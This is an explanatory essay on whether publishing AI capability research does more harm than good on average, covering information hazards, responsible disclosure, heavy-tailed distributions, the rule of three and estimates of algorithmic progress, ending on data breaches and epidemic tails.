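# Whether publishing AI capability research does more harm than good on average when rare outcomes are severe

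## What does the question ask?

Capability research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost, whatever its author intended. Universities and companies have long published much of it in conference papers, on preprint servers and as free software. Most of these results change little, but a few have changed the whole field. Some researchers worry that a future result could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone build a weapon or by bringing about very powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it. The question is whether publishing such research does more harm than good on average, counting those rare cases.

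### What counts as capability research

A cheaper training method is a clear case of capability research. Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the training data, and the computing power for this is expensive. Suppose an engineer finds a way to reach the same performance with half the computation. Even if her aim is to save electricity, the work counts because anyone who reads her paper can use the method to train a stronger model on the old budget.

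Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a mixed case. People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the first model then trains to produce answers that the second one rates highly. Some of the researchers who developed the technique had safety in mind. What people want from an AI system is often too hard to write down as a formula, and human ratings can be used instead. But people will also pay for a model that does what they want, and OpenAI and Anthropic both used the technique in their commercial systems.

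*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) contains a checklist for such cases, in which authors must explain how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. The general capabilities listed include efficiency, scalability, reasoning and planning, but also "helpfulness" and "executing clear instructions", so the cheaper training method and the human feedback technique would both count as advancing capabilities. Unlike the training method, the feedback technique also has a safety benefit to weigh against that.

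### Four things an author can publish

Publication here means making a result available beyond a chosen group. A draft is published if it goes on a public website, but not if it goes only to five trusted colleagues. An author can publish one or more of four things.

A method is a description of how to do something. Readers still need skill, data and computing power to use it. Code is the program that carries out the method, so readers who have it don't need to rebuild the method from the description. Weights are the numbers a model ends up with after training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it, and can also alter it. The developer cannot recall copies. Measurements are the results of tests of what a model can do, such as how often it finds security flaws in software.

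Measurements may do harm even though they contain no instructions and so look the most harmless of the four. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave two reasons to think so in *Information Hazards* (2011), which predates the present debate and defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. First, a general idea can create such a risk without any detailed data. Sometimes showing that a thing is possible is enough, because others then know that copying it will be worth the effort. Second, someone who wants to do harm must search among countless ways of doing it, and a discussion of the most potent ones shortens the search even if every fact in it was already public. *Model Evaluations for Extreme Risks*, which proposes tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models, also describes ways in which work on such tests could cause unintended harm.

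Too little information also causes problems. According to *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, outside researchers who test an AI model often cannot draw conclusions from what they observe because they do not know enough about how the developer designed and trained the model.

Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness has several dimensions and that each is a matter of degree. For example, a laboratory can release test scores but withhold the weights, or release the weights without describing the training method. The question "is openness good?" therefore has no single answer.

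### Harms and goods

Published results can lead to severe harm in two ways. One is misuse, the deliberate harmful use of a published result. The other is acceleration, which brings a level of AI capability forward in time and leaves the world less time to prepare for it. Acceleration can cause harm even if nobody intends any. Bostrom's 2011 typology put risks from an adversary who gains information under a different heading from risks that come with progress itself. He illustrated the second kind with nuclear physics, which many physicists had entered for the joy of discovery. Their early work in quantum and particle physics laid the theoretical ground for the atomic bomb.

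On the other hand, publishing spreads useful techniques to more people at little cost, lets outsiders check claims and find faults, and helps safety researchers build on each other's work. It also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI, and the power that comes with them, to itself.

### What "on average" means

The expected impact of publishing a result is the sum of all its possible effects, good and bad, each multiplied by its probability. This can be very different from the most likely outcome. For example, a homeowner's house will almost certainly not burn down this year, but fire may still account for most of the homeowner's expected loss because it would cost so much more than a broken window.

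The sum should include only the counterfactual impact of publication, which is the difference between what happens if an author publishes a result and what would have happened otherwise. If a rival group is going to announce the same finding in June, publishing it in January makes it available five months earlier, for both good and bad uses. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a project proposal addressed to AI safety researchers, says the best argument for not worrying about one's effect on capabilities is that someone else would probably do the work within six months. Its author mostly accepts this argument, but knew of nobody who had examined it thoroughly and suspected that researchers who want to continue their projects have a motive to find it convincing.

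A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are common enough that a few cases can make up much of the total. Wealth has a heavy tail, since a single billionaire may own more than everyone else in a town combined, whereas the tallest person in the town adds almost nothing to its residents' combined height. If the effects of research are distributed more like wealth than height, a few papers determine whether the average effect is good or bad, and looking at typical papers reveals little about it. The extreme effects can be good or bad. Writers on charity have long emphasized the rare projects that do enormous good, and Kokotajlo and Oprea's *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020) argues that the same reasoning supports the existence of rare projects that do enormous harm.

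### Publishing compared with what?

Whether publishing a result does more harm than good depends on what the author would do instead. She could delay publication, release only part of the result (for example, the paper without the code), share it with a few people she trusts, or stay silent. Publishing may be better than one of these alternatives and worse than another.

Suppose a computer security researcher finds a serious flaw in widely used software. If she stays silent, someone with worse intentions may find it. If she publishes at once, attackers can exploit it before a fix exists. By custom, she tells the developers first and announces the flaw publicly once they have had time to fix it. Immediate publication might well be better than permanent silence, but it is worse than publication a few weeks later, so an argument that compares publishing only with silence would miss the best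 option. Several experts who spoke to the news site Axios in 2018 saw this custom, known in the security field as responsible disclosure, as a possible model for the rest of computer science. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* describes two ways it might be applied. An author would hold a potentially harmful result until an effective countermeasure was ready, or would publish the paper but keep back the code or training data that others could easily repurpose.

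An author can also reverse a decision to delay, but not a decision to publish. This is a reason to lean towards waiting when in doubt, though not a conclusive one, because waiting also delays the benefits and secrecy has its own risks. Bostrom noted in 2011 that a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea can draw attention to its value, and policies that restrict information have often served special interests. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it.

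### A paper and a policy

"Is it good to publish this paper?" and "is it good to have a policy of publishing papers like this one?" are different questions, and the answers can conflict.

A policy of openness changes incentives in a way that a single decision to publish does not. Bostrom considered how this affects the speed of AI progress. If one laboratory chooses to be more open than its commercial interest requires, other groups gain its ideas while their own reasons to invest in research stay much the same. Progress probably quickens, although he mentions an economic model in which, under some assumptions, even this kind of generosity crowds out more private research than it adds. A law or professional norm that pushes every developer towards openness also spreads ideas and reduces duplicated work, but each firm loses some of the profit that secrecy or patents would have brought it,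 and may therefore spend less on research. Bostrom could not say in general which effect is larger. A person could therefore consistently believe that each open paper speeds up AI progress and that a rule of openness would not.

The other reason is that a policy has to cover papers whose effects nobody yet knows, so it must rely on features that someone can see beforehand, such as the topic or how hard the result would be to reproduce. Paul Scharre, who directed the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested to Axios that a harmful finding that is difficult to discover but easy to reproduce is a candidate for withholding. Any rule of this kind will hold back some harmless papers and let some harmful ones through, so it should be judged by its effect across all the papers it covers, rather than by a single mistake. A standing policy of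 secrecy may also make it harder for a laboratory to hire the best researchers, because researchers prefer employers who let them publish and build a reputation. Withholding one paper would hardly affect hiring.

### How the question arose

Bostrom's 2011 typology started from the observation that almost nobody argues for ignorance in general. He catalogued the ways true information can do harm and expressly left open how those harms compare with the benefits. AI took up only a small part of the catalogue.

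The debate turned to AI in particular after the founding of OpenAI, which initially made openness part of its public identity. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which parts of AI research should be open and which closed, and reported that people concerned with AI safety disagreed among themselves. Many feared a world in which a few people control the most powerful systems. Bostrom's paper on openness was already circulating that year and appeared in a journal in 2017. He described it as a preliminary analysis and said he knew of no earlier academic work on the subject. He judged the near-term effects of openness mostly good and the long-term effects uncertain.

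Members of the Future of Computing Academy, a body within the Association for Computing Machinery, then raised the matter with computer scientists in general. Brent Hecht of Northwestern University led their proposal, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), which Communications of the ACM dates to 2018; the 2021 date is that of a later copy. They complained that computer scientists wrote about their work like doctors who described a treatment's benefits but left out its side effects. They proposed a small change to peer review, in which reviewers would require every paper and grant proposal to consider all reasonable broader impacts, both negative and positive, and to back them with evidence. As a first threshold for "reasonable", they suggested any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage.

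They expected authors to object that nobody can foresee how others will use a technology. They answered that authors already make such forecasts whenever they promise benefits, so predicting harms would only take the same effort. They also expected the change to expose some research that does more harm than good, and they advised reviewers to be very critical of grant proposals for such research, since taxpayers should not fund work that hurts them. In their view, conferences should still publish papers of this kind, but the research community should hold a pattern of harmful projects against the people who choose them, as it does with plagiarism.

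The proposal is only partly relevant to rare and severe harm. Its examples were job losses, invasions of privacy, fabricated video and blockchain energy use, all of which were in the news at the time, and a threshold based on media coverage would miss an unprecedented harm. Hecht and colleagues also asked authors, in most cases, to list effects without adding them up, whereas judging expected impact requires some way of comparing benefits and harms. They accepted that authors and reviewers would disagree about how to compare different kinds of benefit and harm, and replied that a list does not require them to agree.

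Scharre and Jack Clark, then strategy and communications director at OpenAI, which was about three years old, told Axios that authors should withhold harmful papers in rare cases. Clark granted that this would definitely set research back, but said that refusing to slow down amounts to "saying scientific progress is more important than societal stability".

In 2023 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, had the same argument about their own work. They disagreed over whether human feedback training had sped up the commercial race in AI, and over whether researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, should publish their findings. The worry about interpretability is that understanding a system better can also help people build a stronger one. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits close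 study of attention, the component a language model uses to weigh different parts of a text, with many fundamental improvements to models. The paper offers this in defence of the field, but a cautious reader could take it as a reason to keep some findings private. Supporters of publication replied that far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities, so interpretability would benefit more from a wider readership. One compromise was to send findings with a high potential for capability gains to a small trusted circle first, and to publish the rest widely.

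## How can publishing be harmful on average if almost every paper is harmless?

Publishing can do harm on average even if nearly every paper does some good, because one very large loss can outweigh hundreds of small gains.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers publish 1,000 papers, and we could score each by how much better or worse off the world is than if it had not been published. A score of +1 means slightly better off. In this imaginary example, 989 papers score +1 each. Ten score +50 each, perhaps because they lead to better medicines. One scores −2,000 because someone uses it to cause serious damage.

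The ordinary papers add up to +989 and the ten very good ones to +500, for a total of +1,489. Adding the one harmful paper, at −2,000, brings the total to −511, or about −0.5 per paper. The average is negative even though 999 of the 1,000 papers did good.

If the one loss were half as large and every other paper stayed the same, the total would rise to +489 and the average to about +0.5. Two people could therefore agree about the other 999 papers and still disagree about whether publishing was worthwhile, because one thinks the worst case is twice as bad as the other does. The probability of the loss matters as much as its size. If a loss of 2,000 came once in every 2,000 papers instead of once in every 1,000, the average would also be about +0.5.

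The ten very good papers can also change the answer. When the loss is 1,000, leaving them out lowers the total from +489 to −11, so someone who counted the disaster but not those papers would wrongly conclude that publishing did more harm than good.

These totals assume that researchers publish everything. If someone could recognise the disastrous paper beforehand and withhold it, the other 999 would together be worth +1,489, so the value of a publication policy also depends on how well it screens papers.

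### What a clean record can prove

Researchers have published a great many papers, and few people could name one that caused a catastrophe. This record is weaker evidence than it looks that publishing is safe on average.

Suppose an auditor who doesn't know the numbers in the example examines 200 papers, each with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of being a disaster. There is about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) that she finds no disaster, in which case she will typically estimate that a paper is worth +1.5 on average. In most of the remaining cases she finds exactly one disaster, and her estimate drops to about −8.5. She will almost never get an answer near the true figure of −0.5. Most auditors in her position would report, with data to support them, that publishing is safe and beneficial.

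A longer record of harmless papers gives more reassurance, but slowly. Surgeons face the same problem when they judge a new operation that has not yet killed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) appeared when keyhole surgery was spreading quickly and surgeons were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of operations. It reminded readers that if a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. It credits this "rule of three" to Hanley, a Canadian statistician who published it in 1983. Applied to research, the rule means that after 1,000 papers without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

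The rule estimates the highest disaster rate at which a record with no disasters would still occur at least 5% of the time. If each paper has a probability p of causing a disaster, the probability that n papers cause none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

In the example, the benefits and harms of publishing balance when a disaster worth −2,000 happens about once in 1,340 papers. It would take about 4,000 papers without a disaster to bring the upper limit on the disaster rate below that. If the disaster were a hundred times worse, it would take about 400,000. The worse the possible harm, the more papers without a disaster are needed, and no field of research has published enough for the most severe harms.

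The rule also assumes that every paper carries the same risk and that people would recognise a disaster if one happened. Neither is safe to assume for AI. New papers describe more capable systems than old ones did, so the record of old papers may not apply to them. A harm may also appear years after publication and have several causes, and people may then fail to trace it to the paper.

The upper limit of 3 in 1,000 is the highest rate that fits comfortably with the evidence, not the most reasonable estimate. Someone who used it as an estimate in the example would conclude that the average paper is worth −4.5, and might ban publication because of a number chosen for caution. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits can backfire when people use them this way in later decisions, and it recommends Bayesian inference instead. The analyst starts with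 a prior, a distribution that expresses what she already believes about the rate, updates it with the record, and then uses the whole range of rates that results.

However, the choice of prior can decide the answer. Some priors are meant to express ignorance, but the same paper cautions that they can lead to conflicting recommendations, as they do here. A formula from the eighteenth-century mathematician Laplace treats every disaster rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. After 1,000 harmless papers, it puts the chance that the next one is a disaster at 1 in 1,002, which makes the average value of a paper about −0.5. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 1. It gives a chance of about 1 in 2,002, and the average becomes +0.5. The sign changes even though both calculations use the same record, which contains no disaster. To do better,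 the analyst needs information about the risk, such as who could use a given result to do harm and what else they would need.

### How a few cases come to dominate

The example assumed a single disaster. Heavy tails can also arise naturally, for example through multiplication.

Suppose a paper's effect is the product of several independent factors, such as how many people read it, what share of them can use it, and how much it improves their work. Doubling one factor adds more to the effect than halving it takes away. An effect of 1 becomes either 2 or 0.5, which average 1.25. When there are many such factors, a few papers score high on most of them and have enormous effects.

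*Paper Highlight* (2022), a summary of *Log-Normal Distributions Across the Sciences* by Limpert and colleagues, explains that adding many independent quantities produces a normal distribution, or bell curve. Multiplying them produces a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the product follows a bell curve.

The standard deviation of the natural logarithm, σ, determines how unequal a lognormal distribution is. The mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median, so it rises very quickly above the typical case as σ grows. Eight factors that each double or halve the effect with equal chance give a σ of about 2, and nineteen give about 3.

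| σ | Mean divided by median | Share of papers below the mean | Share of the total held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 69% | 9% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 84% | 37% |
| 3 | 90 | 93% | 75% |

At σ = 3, a reader who used a typical paper to estimate the average harm would underestimate it by a factor of 90.

A few extreme cases dominate a lognormal quantity only when it varies widely. Dodds (2020), in the lecture slides *Lognormals and friends*, lists the lognormal among the heavy-tailed distributions, and *Paper Highlight* gives human height as an example of a lognormal quantity. But the σ of height is only about 0.04, so the tallest 1% of people account for about 1.1% of everyone's combined height. Even if a paper's effect is a product of several factors, we need to know how much those factors vary before concluding that a few papers dominate the total.

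The Pareto distribution has a heavier tail than any lognormal. The fraction of cases larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^α, where the exponent α controls how fast large cases become rare. As long as α is above 1, the top fraction q of cases holds q^(1−1/α) of the total. The top 1% therefore holds 22% of the total when α is 1.5, and 66% when α is 1.1. This share is hard to estimate in practice, because data on rare events often cannot distinguish between two exponents this close.

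When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. At exactly 1, effects above a given size become half as common each time that size doubles. Effects between 1 and 2 then add as much to the mean as effects between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8, and so on without end. Real harms have a limit because there are only so many people to hurt, so the true mean is finite, but its value depends on a guess about the largest event that could ever happen.

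Collecting more data may not help either. The lecture *Heavy-Tailed Distributions* gives the example of the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often on both sides. The average of any number of draws from it has the same distribution as a single draw. Averaging a million observations gives no better an estimate of the centre than a single observation does, because occasionally a new value is large enough to outweigh all the earlier ones.

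### Can the argument for a good tail support a bad one?

Lognormal and Pareto distributions contain only positive values, so they can describe how unequal benefits are, or how unequal harms are, but not how the two combine. *Counterproductive Altruism* examines how they combine in charity, and its arguments apply fairly well to research.

Effective altruists, who look for the ways to do the most good, often claim that the best charities do orders of magnitude more good than average ones and produce a substantial part of the total. Kokotajlo and Oprea's *Counterproductive Altruism* calls this the Heavy Tail Hypothesis and applies three existing arguments for it to harm as well: arguments from striking examples, from systematic studies and from the inefficiency of the "market" for doing good.

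Of these arguments, the one about markets extends well to harm. In an ordinary market, competition tends to remove exceptional bargains, and a firm that makes its customers worse off tends to lose them. Neither check applies to publication, because an author receives only a small part of the benefit when strangers use her result well and bears almost none of the harm when they use it badly. Systematic studies are less helpful. Studies of health programmes, for example, mostly compare how much good different programmes do and seldom find one whose direct effects are harmful, so they are better evidence for rare, very good outcomes than for rare, very bad ones.

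Kokotajlo and Oprea also offer new arguments, including one about crowding out. If you pursue any goal that would do enormous good, there is some chance that you will succeed where nobody else would have. There is also some chance, perhaps a smaller one, that you will displace someone who would have done it better. The loss would then be as large as the gain from your success.

A group might publish a mediocre test for dangerous behaviour in AI models, and the field might adopt it. A stronger group, a few months from finishing a much better test, might then drop its work because the field already has one. The field would end up with a worse test than if the first group had not published.

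Crowding out can therefore make well-meant work harmful, but the loss can't be larger than the value of the work that someone else would have done. It cannot explain a loss of 2,000 in a field whose best papers are worth 50. And if the possible gain and loss are the same size, the average stays positive as long as displacement is less likely than success. With a 5% chance of gaining some amount and a 1% chance of losing it, the expected gain is still 4% of that amount. Crowding out can also prevent harm, since a paper might lead a rival to drop a project that would have done great harm. A disaster much larger than any benefit requires a different mechanism, such as misuse or acceleration.

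Kokotajlo and Oprea also argue that the effectiveness of a charitable project is usually the product of many independent quantities, so they expect its distribution to be at least as heavy-tailed as a lognormal. *Effectiveness*, a blog post about comparing charities, similarly argues that the product of several quantities can be lognormal even if each one follows a bell curve.

If the factors vary enough, this is a good reason to expect some papers to matter far more than others, but not, on its own, to expect large harms. A product of positive numbers is always positive, and a lognormal quantity never falls below zero. For a paper to do harm, at least one factor must be able to go negative. In research, that factor could be the intentions of the people who use a result, or whether the result helps attackers more than defenders.

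Even a factor of this kind may not make the average negative, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. Suppose the direction of a paper's effect is +1 in nine cases out of ten and −1 in the tenth, and direction is independent of size. The average direction is +0.8, so the average effect is 0.8 times the average size and is positive however heavy the tails are. If harmful papers are a minority, they can outweigh the others only if their effects are larger on average.

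The harm from a few papers might outweigh the benefits of all the others, because destroying things is often faster than building them, and some losses, such as human extinction, are permanent. But a useful method can spread through a whole economy and bring benefits for decades, whereas people who suffer harm usually try to stop it. Neither consideration is strong enough to settle the question without looking at particular kinds of research.

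Modeling each paper's net effect as its benefit minus its harm, each a product of several factors, repairs the argument. It is also more realistic, because most results do some good and some harm. The net effect can have a heavy tail on either side.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the benefits and harms of papers follow independent lognormal distributions. The median benefit is 20 and the median harm is 1. Benefits have a σ of 1, so the average benefit is about 33. Harms vary much more, with a σ of 3, so the average harm is about 90. About 83% of papers do more good than harm, but the average net benefit is about −57. If the σ for harms is 2, the average harm is only about 7.4 and the average net benefit is about +26. The medians are the same in both cases, so studying typical papers would not show which case is true.

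Their last argument that bears on publication is that, before anyone has studied a project, a reasonable person's uncertainty about its value will range over many orders of magnitude and may include large harms as well as large benefits. An author deciding whether to publish is in this position, since she has to act on what she believes beforehand. But uncertainty that extends equally far towards harm and benefit doesn't favour either publishing or withholding, and investigation may narrow it. The argument therefore supports looking into a paper's possible effects more than it supports withholding the paper.

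### What determines the sign

A heavy tail alone does not determine whether the average is positive or negative. If a fraction p of papers does net harm, the average effect is (1 − p) × G − p × H, where G is the average net benefit of the other papers and H is the average net harm of the harmful ones. In the 1,000-paper example, p is 0.001, G is about 1.49 and H is 2,000. A heavy tail of benefit raises G and a heavy tail of harm raises H, so finding the sign requires estimating the probability and size of the extremes on both sides.

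This conflicts with a shortcut that *Counterproductive Altruism* attributes to the philosopher William MacAskill, which is to treat the value of a class of projects as roughly that of its best member. Kokotajlo and Oprea reply that a class can do harm overall even if almost every member does good. Judging a class by its worst member is no better. If the worst of the 1,000 papers caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 2,000, it would do twice as much harm as the ten best together do good, but the total would still be positive because the other 989 papers are worth +1 each.

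## Do the effects of AI research really have heavy tails?

A few AI papers have been far more influential than the rest, and two inventions may account for most of the measured gains in how efficiently developers can train language models. The evidence about harm is much weaker. The harm from wars, epidemics and data breaches appears to have heavy tails, but no data set links AI papers to severe harm.

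### Citations and patents

Citation counts are the easiest way to compare papers. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* fits a Pareto tail to the counts for papers with at least 100 citations. The fitted exponent corresponds to an α of about 2.04 in the previous section's formula, which means that the top 1% of these papers would receive about 10% of the group's citations.

Other curves fit citation counts at least as well as a Pareto. *Distributions for cited articles from individual subjects and years* (2015) examines sets of up to 5,000 articles, each set from one subject and one year, with about ten years of citations. A lognormal fits the most cited articles slightly better than a Pareto, and fits much better when more of the less-cited articles are included. In *The Scaling Relationship between Citation-Based Performance and Scientific Collaboration in Natural Sciences*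 (2015), a Pareto is plausible, but a version in which the highest counts are rarer fits better. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) finds citations compatible with both the Pareto and the lognormal, and notes that only an extremely large data set could tell them apart. All these curves describe very unequal citation counts, and they differ mainly in how often they predict a paper far more cited than any so far.

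Citations are a poor measure of a paper's impact, though. They show how often researchers mention it, whereas its effects depend on what people do with it. Engineers can build products on a method, and criminals can misuse it, without citing the paper. Researchers also cite papers to criticise them. Citation counts can't be negative, so a paper that did great harm could have the same count as one that did great good.

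Some influential results first appear outside papers. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the records in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One early record introduced Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training. According to *Aster* (2026), developers later used Muon to train Kimi K2, a large language model.

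Patent values come a little closer to measuring use, because they reflect what an invention earns. They are also very unequal, and many patents earn their owners almost nothing. But an owner's income leaves out most of the benefit and all of the harm to other people.

### Did a few inventions drive AI progress?

In AI, researchers can measure how much computation an invention saves. An invention that reaches the same performance with half the computation gives a twofold gain. Because gains multiply, researchers have to use logarithms to calculate each invention's share of the total. For example, two tenfold gains make a hundredfold gain, and each contributes half.

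In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation relating a model's prediction error to its size, training data and publication date. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, this would mean about a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but they called that extrapolation naive and noted that their data contained no gain so large.

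Their equation assumes that progress is smooth over time, so it cannot show which inventions mattered. They separately estimated the effect of the transformer, the network design that most language models have used since 2017. It gave a gain of about 7.2-fold (interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about 20% of the total. By this estimate, most of the progress came from other improvements.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to individual inventions. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older or different version, and measured how much computation each variant needed to reach the same error. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. The improvements also overlapped. Together with the transformer itself, they gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the older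 type of network that transformers replaced, rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, from about eightfold at an easy error target to 29-fold at a harder one. A transformer without four of its later refinements improved with scale almost as fast as the modern version, so those refinements seem to help by about the same factor at any size.

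The second large gain came from correcting earlier advice about model size. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra computation for larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that training data should grow as fast as model size, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate the benefit of switching to this rule. Part of the measured progress may therefore have come from undoing an earlier paper's mistake, though it is unclear how many developers had followed the old advice.

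Extended to the scale of notable models in 2023, the estimates are as follows.

| Change | Gain | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other improvements they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The new total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate, and the transformer's share rises from about 20% to 72%. Much of the progress after 2017 that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas may have come from the transformer alone, whose advantage grew as developers used more computation. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount by current standards, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

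The share of the gain due to the transformer and Chinchilla scaling is more reliable than the total gain. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, and the largest model had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures depend on extending two lines far beyond the data. If the difference between the lines' slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling still accounted for most of the gain in every such variation.

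Ho later accepted, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that much of the progress could have come from scaling up a handful of inventions, but he didn't want to rely too much on one paper that extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) raised an objection to Ho's own estimate, which Ho took seriously. If the quality of a developer's unrecorded methods affects how much computation it chooses to use, the 2024 equation cannot separate their effects. Ho thought this might mean progress had been as much as nine times slower than he had estimated.

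Some later writers think progress depends even more on a few inventions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach and colleagues underrated mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a fixed twofold gain, but two studies that Forethought cites found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that grow with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the link between algorithmic progress and scale as conclusively shown, which seems too strong for experiments this small.

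### The case for many small improvements

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes Grace's 2013 review of fields such as chess programs and physics simulations, which found that algorithms tended to improve incrementally, following a fairly smooth curve over the years.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described progress at AI companies in similar terms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes him as saying that companies frequently find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes about twofold, and occasionally about tenfold. Roughly 13 gains of 1.2-fold equal one of tenfold, so the small gains contribute more if they are more than 13 times as common, but Amodei did not give the frequencies. The post's author, who says he is no expert on training language models, doubts that the small gains add up to much. He guesses that improvements to the core learning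 method since 2018, apart from the transformer, amount to less than tenfold, and he suspects Amodei of counting some hardware gains twice.

The NanoGPT speedrun fits Amodei's description well. The first ten records reduced training time from 45 minutes to 7.8, and no single record cut it by more than a factor of 1.5. By the time *Aster* appeared in 2026, the record was 95.2 seconds and the latest improvement was 1.6%. But everyone in the contest trains a small transformer on the same hardware, so the contest could not have revealed an invention whose advantage appears only in much larger models.

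Better training data is probably the largest omission from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined publicly known training methods with public data sets, both from various years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better methods gave a 3.7-fold gain. Better data came from larger collections of web pages and repeated refinements in filtering, which looks more like steady work than a single breakthrough. These experiments were also small, and Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. Their earliest method, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so they could not have detected the jump that Gundlach and colleagues found.

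The two sets of results are compatible if one very large jump in 2017 came before years of smaller gains. A few inventions probably dominated the efficiency gains from new training methods up to 2023, but it is less clear that they dominated AI progress as a whole. For example, Gundlach and colleagues left out the later training that teaches models to reason at length, and they cite an estimate that it produced a tenfold gain.

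Much of the know-how may also be private. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that progress shared across developers improved efficiency 7.5-fold over its sample period, while developers differed by up to 61-fold in the computation they needed for the same capability. A list of famous papers would miss most of those differences.

Even a precise figure for the transformer's efficiency gain would not measure the impact of publishing the transformer paper. Efficiency is only one step towards effects on people's lives, and someone else might have found the same design. Forethought argues that this kind of invention becomes easier to notice as computing budgets grow, because even a poor version clearly beats the old method.

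### Estimating a tail from a few cases

Harm is harder to study because the important cases are rare. To estimate α, an analyst chooses a threshold above which losses seem to follow a Pareto curve and discards the smaller ones. She divides each remaining loss by the threshold and averages the natural logarithms of the results. The maximum likelihood estimate of α, the value that makes the observed losses most probable, is 1 divided by that average. Some analysts instead plot the data on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line, but *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* found that this tends to give wrong answers.

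Suppose the threshold is 10 and the analyst has four losses above it: 12, 15, 30 and 200. Her estimate of the tail index is 0.85, which implies an infinite mean. Removing just the loss of 200 would raise the estimate to 1.78, which implies a finite mean.

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many disasters, because the standard error is roughly the estimated tail exponent divided by the square root of the number of disasters. With 25 disasters and an estimate of 1.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 1.53. At the lower end the mean loss is infinite, and at the upper end the top 1% of disasters cause about 20% of the total loss.

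The choice of threshold adds further uncertainty. Excluding ordinary cases, which may follow a different curve, requires a high threshold, and that leaves very few cases to work with. The analyst also has to assume that a Pareto distribution is the right curve.

### Data breaches, epidemics and wars

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, studied how many people's personal information each data breach exposed. They estimated α at 0.7, give or take 0.1, and found the same value for different types and sizes of organisation. With an α this low, doubling the length of the record multiplies the typical total by about 2.7, because a longer period gives more chances for an enormous breach.

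*Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) reports that other researchers have modelled the size of breaches with a lognormal distribution, which has a heavy tail but a finite average. Financial losses also seem to have heavy tails. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) covers losses from 2008 to 2020, and its categories with the highest average losses include misconfigured computer systems and unauthorised data collection by organisations. Many large losses therefore did not involve attackers, so attackers' use of published research cannot explain them.

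*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) makes the best-known claim about epidemics, based on 72 of them from the plague of Athens to COVID-19. It concluded that deaths from epidemics have such a heavy tail that the mean of the fitted distribution may be infinite. A small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution can badly underestimate the danger. If the tail exponent α were 1.1, the worst 1 in 72 epidemics would cause about two thirds of all epidemic deaths in the long run, yet there would be a 37% chance that a record of 72 contained none that bad.

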